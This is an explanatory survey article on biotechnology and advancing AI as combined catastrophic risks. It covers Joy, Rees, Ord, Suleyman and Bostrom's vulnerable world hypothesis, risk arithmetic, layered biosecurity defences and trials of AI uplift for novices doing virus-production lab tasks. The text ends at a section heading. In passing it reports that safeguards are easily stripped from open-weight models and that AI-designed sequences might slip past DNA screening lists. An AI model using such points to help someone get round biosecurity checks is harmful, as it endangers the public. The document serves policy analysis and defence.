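# Biotechnology and other destructive technologies alongside advancing AI, and how national governments can contain them

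## How AI and biotechnology came to be treated as one problem

Biotechnology is the use of living things, or parts of them, to make products and alter organisms. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought. Both are advancing fast and promise large benefits for medicine and the economy, but both could also help someone kill very large numbers of people. In the twentieth century, governments mostly dealt with weapons of mass destruction one type at a time, with separate treaties for nuclear, chemical and biological arms. Since about 2000, some scientists and technologists have argued that this approach is no longer suitable. The danger of the newer technologies lies largely in knowledge, which costs almost nothing to copy, and progress in AI also speeds up biology.

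### Basic terms

*Machine intelligence*, or advanced AI, means AI systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work, unlike a program that only plays chess. Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* defines *synthetic biology*, a part of biotechnology, as the ability to design new organisms or redesign existing biological systems.

Knowledge, tools and materials are *dual use* when they can be used for both good and harm. Research into which mutations make a virus more infectious lets health agencies watch for those mutations in the wild, but it could also help someone make such a virus. A ban aimed at the harmful use therefore tends to block the beneficial use as well.

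A *catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that kills very large numbers of people or cripples civilization. Some philosophers write about a narrower class, existential catastrophes. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines these as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia, according to a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The distinction matters when reading Ord's estimates. Covid-19 may have killed more than 25 million people, according to his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, but it was not an existential threat.

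*Containment* is the set of technical, legal and political measures that prevent a technology's worst uses while allowing its ordinary ones. The word once referred to the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion. Suleyman and Bhaskar broaden the term to include the ability to shut a technology down altogether.

### From Joy's essay to Ord's estimates

The worry reached a wide public through *Why the future doesn’t need us*, an article in the magazine Wired by Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy compared the weapons of the twentieth century with what he expected from the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons, he pointed out, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large. He expected that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither rare materials nor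 large facilities. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and he thought self-replication made it worse because an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can multiply. Companies were also developing these technologies for sale, so inspectors would have no clear way to separate civil from military work.

Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up certain lines of research. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. As he told it, the Americans had realized that such weapons take enormous effort to create but little to copy, so creating them would arm America's enemies. He admitted that relinquishing commercial technologies would require inspection on an unprecedented scale and require people to give up some privacy. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) rejected his proposal and called it arrogant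 to suppose that human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do. That is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know which research will end badly, but it gives little reason to be confident that none of it will.

Joy's three fields have aged unevenly. The self-copying nanomachines he feared have not appeared, while his point about genetics has only become more pressing.

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, applied the argument to individuals. His book *Our Final Century* came out in 2003. In an article that spring, *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) imagined millions of people each with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one act of madness or one mistake would be enough to cause catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed a related idea, the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Rees suspected that society would never get that far,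 because long before then millions of people would have the means to match the worst terrorist attacks of the day, and repeated attacks might wear society down. He gave civilization no better than even odds of lasting the century, which Tickell, reviewing the book, thought too gloomy. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, found few remedies in it beyond narrowing the gap between rich and poor and learning to tolerate surveillance of a kind once confined to police states.

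Rees bet money on his forecast that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within six months, starting no later than the end of 2020, as Matt Ridley recounts in the Spectator. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker writes that both men agreed Rees would win if Covid had come from a laboratory, and that they finally let a question on the forecasting site Metaculus decide. Pinker won, but he concedes that this does not resolve the scientific question. Twenty years of warnings therefore produced one good test, and its result is still uncertain. A government that wants to learn from past biological disasters faces the same problem, since it may never find out whether a given outbreak was an accident.

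Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimated the chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Its estimate for all risks combined was 1 in 6.

The figure for pandemics depends on the difference between engineered and natural pathogens. The estimate for natural pandemics is only about 1 in 10,000, because humanity has already survived some 2,000 centuries of natural dangers. If those dangers had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been roughly two in a billion. That record is no reason for confidence about a pathogen that someone has designed. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that evolution favours germs that spread,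 and that killing the host is at most a side effect. A weapons programme or a cult, by contrast, may be trying to kill. He thought armies had the resources for this, while cults, which might want to kill everyone, had far fewer.

The figure for AI is cruder. Ord estimated a roughly 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity then keeps control of its future. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives a 10% risk. These are one careful person's guesses, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces Ord's request that readers take only the right order of magnitude from them. The Notre Dame reviewer went further, arguing that there is so little hard evidence that a sufficiently sceptical reader could put the total risk at 1 in 1,000. The ranking of the risks seems more reliable than the numbers,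 particularly the gap between natural and engineered pandemics, which is supported by an argument.

By February 2024 Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI but no clear direction. By then, however, he was connecting the two. He reasoned that very few people want to release a catastrophic pathogen, but as more people become able to, the chance grows that one of them wants to. Biotechnology was already increasing the number of people with that ability, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, would increase it faster unless developers removed the relevant abilities from them.

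### Suleyman's case for containment

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, wrote a book with Michael Bhaskar about the pairing of AI and synthetic biology. *The Coming Wave* (2023) opens with a chapter titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and has a later one titled "Containment Must Be Possible".

The case for "not possible" starts from history. Almost every basic technology, Suleyman and Bhaskar write, has become cheaper and easier to use and has ended up everywhere. Its inventors lose their hold on it. Henry Ford had no power over car accidents, and the builders of the atomic bomb had none, decades later, over nuclear war, to take two examples from the passage that Rowe (2025) reprinted as *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*. Four features make the new technologies harder still to hold back:

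- asymmetry: a small group can do disproportionate damage;
- hyper-evolution: they improve very quickly;
- omni-use: they serve an enormous range of purposes;
- autonomy: some of them can act without a person directing each step.

States also want to lead in these technologies for prestige and security, and firms want profits, so each has a reason to keep developing them whatever the others do.

The argument that containment "must be possible" rests on the consequences of the alternatives. If these technologies spread unchecked, many more people could cause a catastrophe. If societies renounce them, they lose tools they may need against disease, climate change and the ageing of their populations. Control tight enough to be certain could itself amount to tyranny. Suleyman looks for a narrow path between these outcomes. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) warns that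 ordinary regulation will not be enough to stay on it, since rules do not stop determined wrongdoers or accidents and do not change a state's strategic reasons for racing ahead.

Showing that humanity needs containment does not show that containment is possible, so most of the book's case depends on the ten practical steps at its end. Three concern engineering and time: a research programme on AI safety and biosafety on the scale of the Apollo moon landings; audits to check that safety measures work; and the use of chokepoints, inputs that few suppliers control, to slow development. Two concern the people who build the technology: critics should help build it, and companies should answer to purposes besides profit. Another two are for governments, which should acquire real technical skill of their own and negotiate international agreements. The last three are a culture of caution among researchers,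 popular movements in favour of containment, and coherence among the measures so that they reinforce each other.

Reviewers disagreed about the book's list of steps. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* found them "generally sensible", but Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave* (2024), called many of them naive. They objected that putting a man on the moon was a hard but well-defined engineering task, whereas an international safety programme has to reconcile parties who disagree about what the task is. They also doubted that any nation or international body could detect and stop uncontained AI development around the world. These objections apply strongly to the steps that need the whole world to act, but much less to audits or technical staff, which one government can pay for on its own. The list also focuses more on AI than on biotechnology,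 although the book presents the two as equally important. In Mitcham and Fuchs's summary, only the first step mentions biology by name.

Suleyman also forecast, in September 2023, that AI would reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years. Those three years are now up, and the forecast, though loose enough to argue over, was not far-fetched. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and 16 hours is the most METR's tests can measure reliably. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research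 acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work.

### Why biology gets most of the attention

Several other technologies are also relevant. Suleyman suggests asking of any technology whether it has one purpose or many, whether its price is falling, whether it depends on scarce resources, and how much a state gains by having it. The answers help distinguish these technologies from one another.

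Nuclear weapons can destroy cities within hours, but they have a single purpose and need materials that few people can get. Suleyman judges that chemical weapons are easier for states to renounce because they bring limited advantages and many drawbacks, and poisons do not keep spreading from person to person. Cyber weapons are code, so they are easy to copy. Joy thought in 2000 that the worst they could do was disable a machine or bring down a network, but that is more serious now that hospitals and power grids run on networks. Autonomous weapons, such as swarms of drones that select targets without a human decision, could let a small force challenge a conventional army, but someone still has to build each drone.

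Biotechnology has several features that make it hard to contain. Its tools have many uses, most of them good, and they are getting cheaper. They need no equivalent of enriched uranium. A contagious agent reproduces, so the number of deaths does not depend on how much of it the attacker produced. It still helps governments that few people have the necessary skills. Suleyman observes this of synthetic biology start-ups, and he expects it to help only in the near term.

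### The chain from knowledge to spread

A biological attack has to pass through a series of stages, and a government can try to stop it at any of them.

| Link | What happens | What AI can add | Where a government can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Someone learns what would cause mass harm | Language models gather and explain scattered expertise | Limits on dangerous research; rules for AI developers |
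| Design | Someone chooses or alters an agent | Biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data, predict or propose molecules | Rules for those models |
| Materials | Someone obtains DNA, organisms and equipment | Little directly | Licences; checks on DNA orders and customers |
| Production | Someone makes a working agent in a laboratory | Advice when experiments fail; automated equipment | Laboratory licensing and inspection |
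| Release | The agent gets out, by intent or by accident | Some help with planning | Policing; laboratory safety rules |
| Spread | The agent passes from person to person | Mainly help for defenders, in detection and vaccine design | Disease surveillance, clean air, vaccines |

AI most directly affects knowledge and design, where the work consists entirely of handling information. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins; DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold has since predicted 200 million. Ord sees no direct effect on existential risk in that example, but he worries that faster progress in biology leaves less time to notice new dangers. AI's effect on production is disputed. Production depends on manual skill and on physical processes working, and experiments are needed to show how far an AI system can make up for a lack of practice.

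An attacker must succeed at every step, so a government does not have to be perfect at blocking any one of them. Accidents, however, begin partway through, with competent people who already have the knowledge and materials and mean no harm. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock escaped from a British research facility through a badly maintained pipe, a leak that checks on customers or chatbots would not have prevented. Wiblin and colleagues report that the authorities renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, and the virus leaked again two weeks later.

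## Why several dangerous technologies at once are harder to contain than one

The chain from knowledge to spread describes one attack by one attacker. A government has to worry about many possible attackers over many years, who can choose among several technologies, and AI may change how many people can use the other technologies. Nick Bostrom published the best-known general account of this problem in 2019.

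### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with good. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. Humanity also has no way to undo an invention once it has been made.

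Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the excluded students would have tried to guess why. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would still have destroyed many cities.

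Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15% is about 1.2 billion deaths. That share is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures.

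The semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly the world as it stands, has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when states think their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

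Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about | "Easy nukes": bombs from glass, metal and a battery |
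| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | "Safe first strike": an enemy can track every missile submarine, so whoever attacks first wins |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up | "Worse global warming": a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and well-meaning people set it off | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter |

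In Type 1, the more destructive a weapon is, the harder it must be to make if civilization is to survive. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five working for a year. If such a team could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it could make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, only one team anywhere would have to succeed, and he would expect civilization to last only a few years.

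Weapons scientists have made the kind of mistake that makes Type 0 plausible. Before the first nuclear test, they correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But they predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the device would contribute nothing.

Bostrom then considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, or establish either extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. Stopping all invention would be close to impossible, and a catastrophe if it worked. Slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection comes first, seems more useful to him. Nielsen (2024) traces the name for this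 approach, differential technological development, to Bostrom's 2002 paper. In biology, it might mean leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

Bostrom guesses that changing the motives of half of the world's destructive people would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilization with a technology that does not exist yet. The number could be one or thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of destructive people lowers it by only three-tenths of an order of magnitude, which helps only if the number required falls within that narrow range.

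The remaining remedies are policing, which would have to cover nearly everyone nearly all the time, and global governance. Policing addresses individuals with easy access to a highly destructive technology, and global governance addresses states with strong reasons to use one (a Type 2a vulnerability). A government facing a single dangerous technology might be able to choose the remedy that suits it, but a government facing several may need both, and the two can conflict. Bostrom notes that strong domestic control has historically helped states fight bloodier wars, so better policing could make a Type 2a vulnerability worse.

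### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson answered an early version of the paper in November 2018 with a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. His factual objection was to a claim common among technologists at the time, that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage. Hanson had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg's index of weapon lethality climbs steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need big support teams.

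This should lower confidence that the danger has been growing steadily. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which is about a threshold that nobody claims the world has crossed. A chart of bomb damage drawn in 1944 would have given no warning of Hiroshima. But the same argument could defend the hypothesis after any number of years without a catastrophe, so it doesn't support the hypothesis either.

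It seems more useful to ask why small actors have stayed weak. If Sandberg is right, it is largely because they lack a support team, and AI systems might supply that expert support. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that controlled trials have already found gains among people with modest scientific backgrounds. But Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biology at the policy institute RAND, says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If the trend Hanson finds missing does appear, it will probably show up in test results before casualty figures.

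His other objections concern method. He cites the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law" and doubts that anyone can weigh unlikely, extreme scenarios that favour more governance against those that favour less. He thinks the policy world responded badly to extreme predictions about nanotechnology like Joy's. He also faults Bostrom for looking for new advantages of strong governance but not for new disadvantages.

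Bostrom largely concedes this last point, writing that his paper covers "almost nothing" of the potential downsides. He does mention that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology could permanently end political progress. By Ord's definition, that could count as an existential catastrophe, on the same scale as the disasters that surveillance is meant to prevent. Hanson's objections therefore weaken the case for worldwide surveillance more than they weaken the hypothesis, which is only about what happens if the default condition persists.

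### What happens as the number of capable actors grows

Suppose that N people or groups are able to misuse a technology catastrophically, and that each does so in a given year with probability q. The chance that one of them refrains is 1 − q. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one misuse is whatever remains:

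1 − (1 − q)^N

The values of q below are only illustrations.

| Capable actors (N) | Yearly chance that each misuses it (q) | At least one misuse in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

At the higher q, a misuse happens about once a century with 100 actors and about once a year with 10,000, even if no actor becomes more malicious. This increase illustrates Ord's worry about widening access. To keep the danger at its original level, a government would have to make each of the 10,000 actors a hundred times less likely to succeed, which is why the first and last rows match.

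The formula assumes independence and a known q, and neither holds exactly. Bostrom points out that one attack would put the idea on everyone's mind, so one misuse may prompt others. Uncertainty about q, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Someone who thinks q is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10,000 has the same average as before, but should put the yearly chance with 10,000 actors at 43% instead of 63%, because there is a 50% chance that nobody is dangerous. The 63% is therefore best read as a warning that risk rises with the number of actors, not as a precise estimate.

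The same arithmetic applies to well-meaning researchers who must each decide whether a dangerous finding is safe to publish. Even if nearly all of them judge correctly, one who judges wrongly can make the finding public, and a larger field is more likely to contain such a person. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In the late 1970s the American magazine The Progressive published secrets about the hydrogen bomb over the Department of Energy's objections, because the article's author thought secrecy was helping to perpetuate such weapons.

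Adding technologies raises the risk in much the same way as adding actors. Three unrelated technologies that each carry a 1% yearly chance of catastrophic misuse carry about a 3% chance together, or 26% over ten years. The risk grows faster when one technology increases the number of people who can use another. Suppose AI raised the number of people capable of making a dangerous pathogen from 100 to 10,000, and each still had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk from biology alone would rise from 1% to 63%, and a ministry that monitored only biology would not see that AI was the cause.

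Several dangerous technologies are harder to contain when they arrive quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. Those discoveries include the atomic bomb and modern biological and chemical weapons, and governments had decades to negotiate treaties about them. Bostrom observes that international agreements take a long time even when the stakes are plain, while a defence could be needed very soon after a vulnerability is recognised. It could even be needed beforehand, if people can deny the danger or officials cannot safely explain it.

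### State risks, step risks and which technology comes first

If AI both adds a danger and changes the others, its timing matters. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. Each year without a defence against asteroids adds another year's chance of an impact. A step risk comes once, with a transition, and making the transition faster does not necessarily reduce it, just as running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. The creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is mainly a step risk.

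Bostrom uses the distinction to ask which technology should arrive first. He expects that superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and that it could also help with dangers that people create (quoted in a reader's notes on *Superintelligence*, 2020). If another dangerous technology arrives before superintelligence, humanity has to face it without that help and still face the AI risk afterwards. Delaying superintelligence also prolongs exposure to war and pandemics, but it gives people time to learn how to control AI, which may make the transition safer.

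Bostrom judged the ongoing risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the risk of the transition to AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of his book. The guide also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of another civilization, so something seems to keep almost all of those stars from producing a civilization that spreads through space. Amodei argues that AI is unlikely to be the obstacle, because an AI that took over and colonized space would be as visible as its makers. If the obstacle lies in humanity's future, it is therefore more likely to come before AI, such as biotechnology or a danger nobody has thought of. One reader replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then not expand into space. The obstacle may also lie in the past, for example in the origin of life. The argument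 is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that the risks before AI are small.

This example uses made-up numbers to show how much the total risk depends on the assumptions. Before advanced AI, the other hazards together carry a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. If AI arrives now, the transition carries a 10% risk. The alternative is to spend 20 years making the transition safer first. The table gives the total risk over 30 years.

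| Other hazards after AI arrives | Risk of the transition after waiting | Total risk if AI comes now | Total risk if AI comes in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to 0.05% a year | 5% | 11.3% | 9.2% |
| Fall to 0.05% a year | 9% | 11.3% | 13.0% |
| Rise to 0.5% a year | 9% | 22.6% | 16.8% |
| Rise to 0.5% a year | 10% (no improvement) | 22.6% | 17.8% |

In the second row, humanity has to survive 20 years at 0.2% risk a year, then a transition with a 9% risk, then ten years at 0.05% a year. The chance of surviving all three is 0.998^20 × 0.91 × 0.9995^10 = 87.0%, so the total risk is 13.0%.

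The result depends most on how AI affects the other hazards. If AI makes them worse, waiting is better even when 20 years of safety research achieve nothing. If AI makes them milder, then with these numbers waiting is better only if the research brings the risk of the transition below about 7.3%. Looking further ahead than 30 years changes the totals but not which option is better.

AI could both increase the danger from other technologies and help protect against them. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines is first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond where planners expected it to be at the end of that submarine's life. If the new sensors could reliably find submarines, that would come close to Bostrom's "safe first strike".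 A workshop summary by the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR, 2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory predicts that AI will help detect covert biological attacks, trace them to their source and develop treatments quickly.

The case for developing AI first also assumes that a superintelligence could protect people. Less capable systems will exist before then, and they may help attackers before anyone can rely on AI for defence. The risks from the other technologies could then rise for some years before falling, and a government would have to manage them with ordinary safeguards during that time.

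### How safeguards add up

Layered defence means making an attacker get past several imperfect safeguards. Suppose each of three safeguards lets through one attacker in ten. The chance of getting past all three is 1 in 1,000, but only if their failures are independent, meaning that an attacker who gets past one is no more likely than anyone else to get past the next. If a single trick defeats all three, the chance is 1 in 10, the same as with one safeguard.

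Most real cases fall between these extremes, partly because attackers differ in skill. Suppose 90% of attackers are novices with a 5% chance of getting past each safeguard, and the other 10% are experts with a 55% chance. Each safeguard on its own still lets through 10% of all attackers, so separate tests would make the system look as good as before. But the chance of passing all three is now about 1.7%, roughly seventeen times higher, and over 99% of the attackers who succeed are experts.

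Safeguards can also share a weakness. Companies that make DNA to order mostly compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) notes that AI design software might propose sequences that do the same harm but look nothing like those on the list. Ten companies using the same list would then protect against those sequences no better than one. Two extra safeguards that each stop 90% of attackers would offset a hundredfold rise in the number of capable people, but only if they do not fail in the same cases as the existing ones.

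*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, released by RAND (2026) on 18 August, is the fullest recent plan of this kind for biology. It covers only very large events. Guerra, its lead author, discusses the threshold of ten times the scale of Covid-19 in a RAND podcast interview, *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Based on the roughly 7 million confirmed Covid deaths, that would be about 70 million deaths, far below Bostrom's 1.2 billion.

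The report proposes nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. One expands the screening of products and customers, to keep materials from people who would misuse them. Two are meant to detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments. The last three are early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks, which are meant to deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed or go unpunished.

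The mix of measures depends on who the attackers might be. Guerra and colleagues sorted them into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group up to a state whose research nearly matches America's. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual, but a state can usually get around such barriers, so others mostly have to deter it by raising the penalty for an attack or the odds of getting caught. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says that safeguards on AI models might stop a lone actor but will not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Even against individuals, these safeguards vary in strength. Her team found that they were cheap and easy to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

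Blocking works on people with few resources, and deterrence works on people who care about the consequences, but some groups are neither poor nor easy to frighten. Bostrom argues that even certain capture would not deter the "apocalyptic residual", his term for people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought both nuclear and biological weapons and, he thinks, would probably have used them. Stopping a group like that depends heavily on detection.

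Detection works best when organizations pool what they know. Someone might try several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy equipment from separate vendors. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that each company would see something ambiguous, and only the combination would look alarming. Pooling can also catch a skilled attacker who has passed every individual check. But it needs a central body to hold the information, and a failure there would affect every company that relies on it.

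CGSR judges that the technologies for strong deterrence and defence are now largely available but that nobody has combined them into a layered system. In May 2026, RAND and the organization Helena brought together 15 experts to turn an earlier set of measures into practical plans. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* presents the dependencies and trade-offs they identified. According to ScholarPeer's account of the August report, the hardest of the nine measures would take more than four years to build, and several would be much less effective if the United States acted alone.

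## How much AI adds to biological danger

Biological risk depends heavily on how many people could carry out an attack, and nobody can count how many more could do so because of AI. Researchers instead measure *uplift*, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do something harmful. The baseline is what people can do with other available help, usually an internet search.

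Language models might help more people make pathogens that already exist, while biological design tools might help skilled people make worse ones. The evidence on language models is more direct, because researchers can give a chatbot to one group, withhold it from another and compare the results.

The first studies did not settle how much AI adds to biological danger. In 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists dual-use information about biology. The exercise had no control group, so it could not show whether a search engine would have done as well (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). RAND then had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from the summer of 2023. It found no significant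 difference in how workable the plans were. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of this early research, described it as immature and often speculative.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI's practical help so far, a trial that the research organization Active Site ran in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants received safety training but no instruction in how to do the work.

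Five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

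After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI may therefore have made no difference or even reduced success, but it is unlikely to have tripled the chance of success. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.3 times. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. It seems fairer to describe these results as modest help, with wide uncertainty, than as no help.

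The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. In other ways it was harder. They could not ask another person for advice or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks, whereas an attacker might keep going for a year. It is hard to say which differences matter more. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders, though according to the paper the funders had no authority over the design.

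The models are also old. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the later weeks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

### What the chatbots got wrong

The closest thing to an update is an analysis of the conversations and notebooks of participants in the same trial, which RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio published in November 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe it in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection. This requires no manual skill, so a chatbot should be good at helping with it.

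Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the others used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four used the wrong method. Twelve of the 29 completed the task, a success rate of 41% at the manual part. The original figures imply a rate of 21%, because they count 56 people as having asked for the right materials. That lower rate made inexperience with manual work look like the main obstacle, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones.

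If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. The true number would probably be somewhat lower, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. This was also the only one of the 22 tracked steps where the AI group ended up behind, which fits the idea that bad advice cancelled out some of the benefit.

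Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The trial's result should therefore count for less as a guide to current systems, but how much less is unknown until someone repeats the trial, because better advice would not fix mistakes people make with their hands.

### Why question-answering results look more alarming

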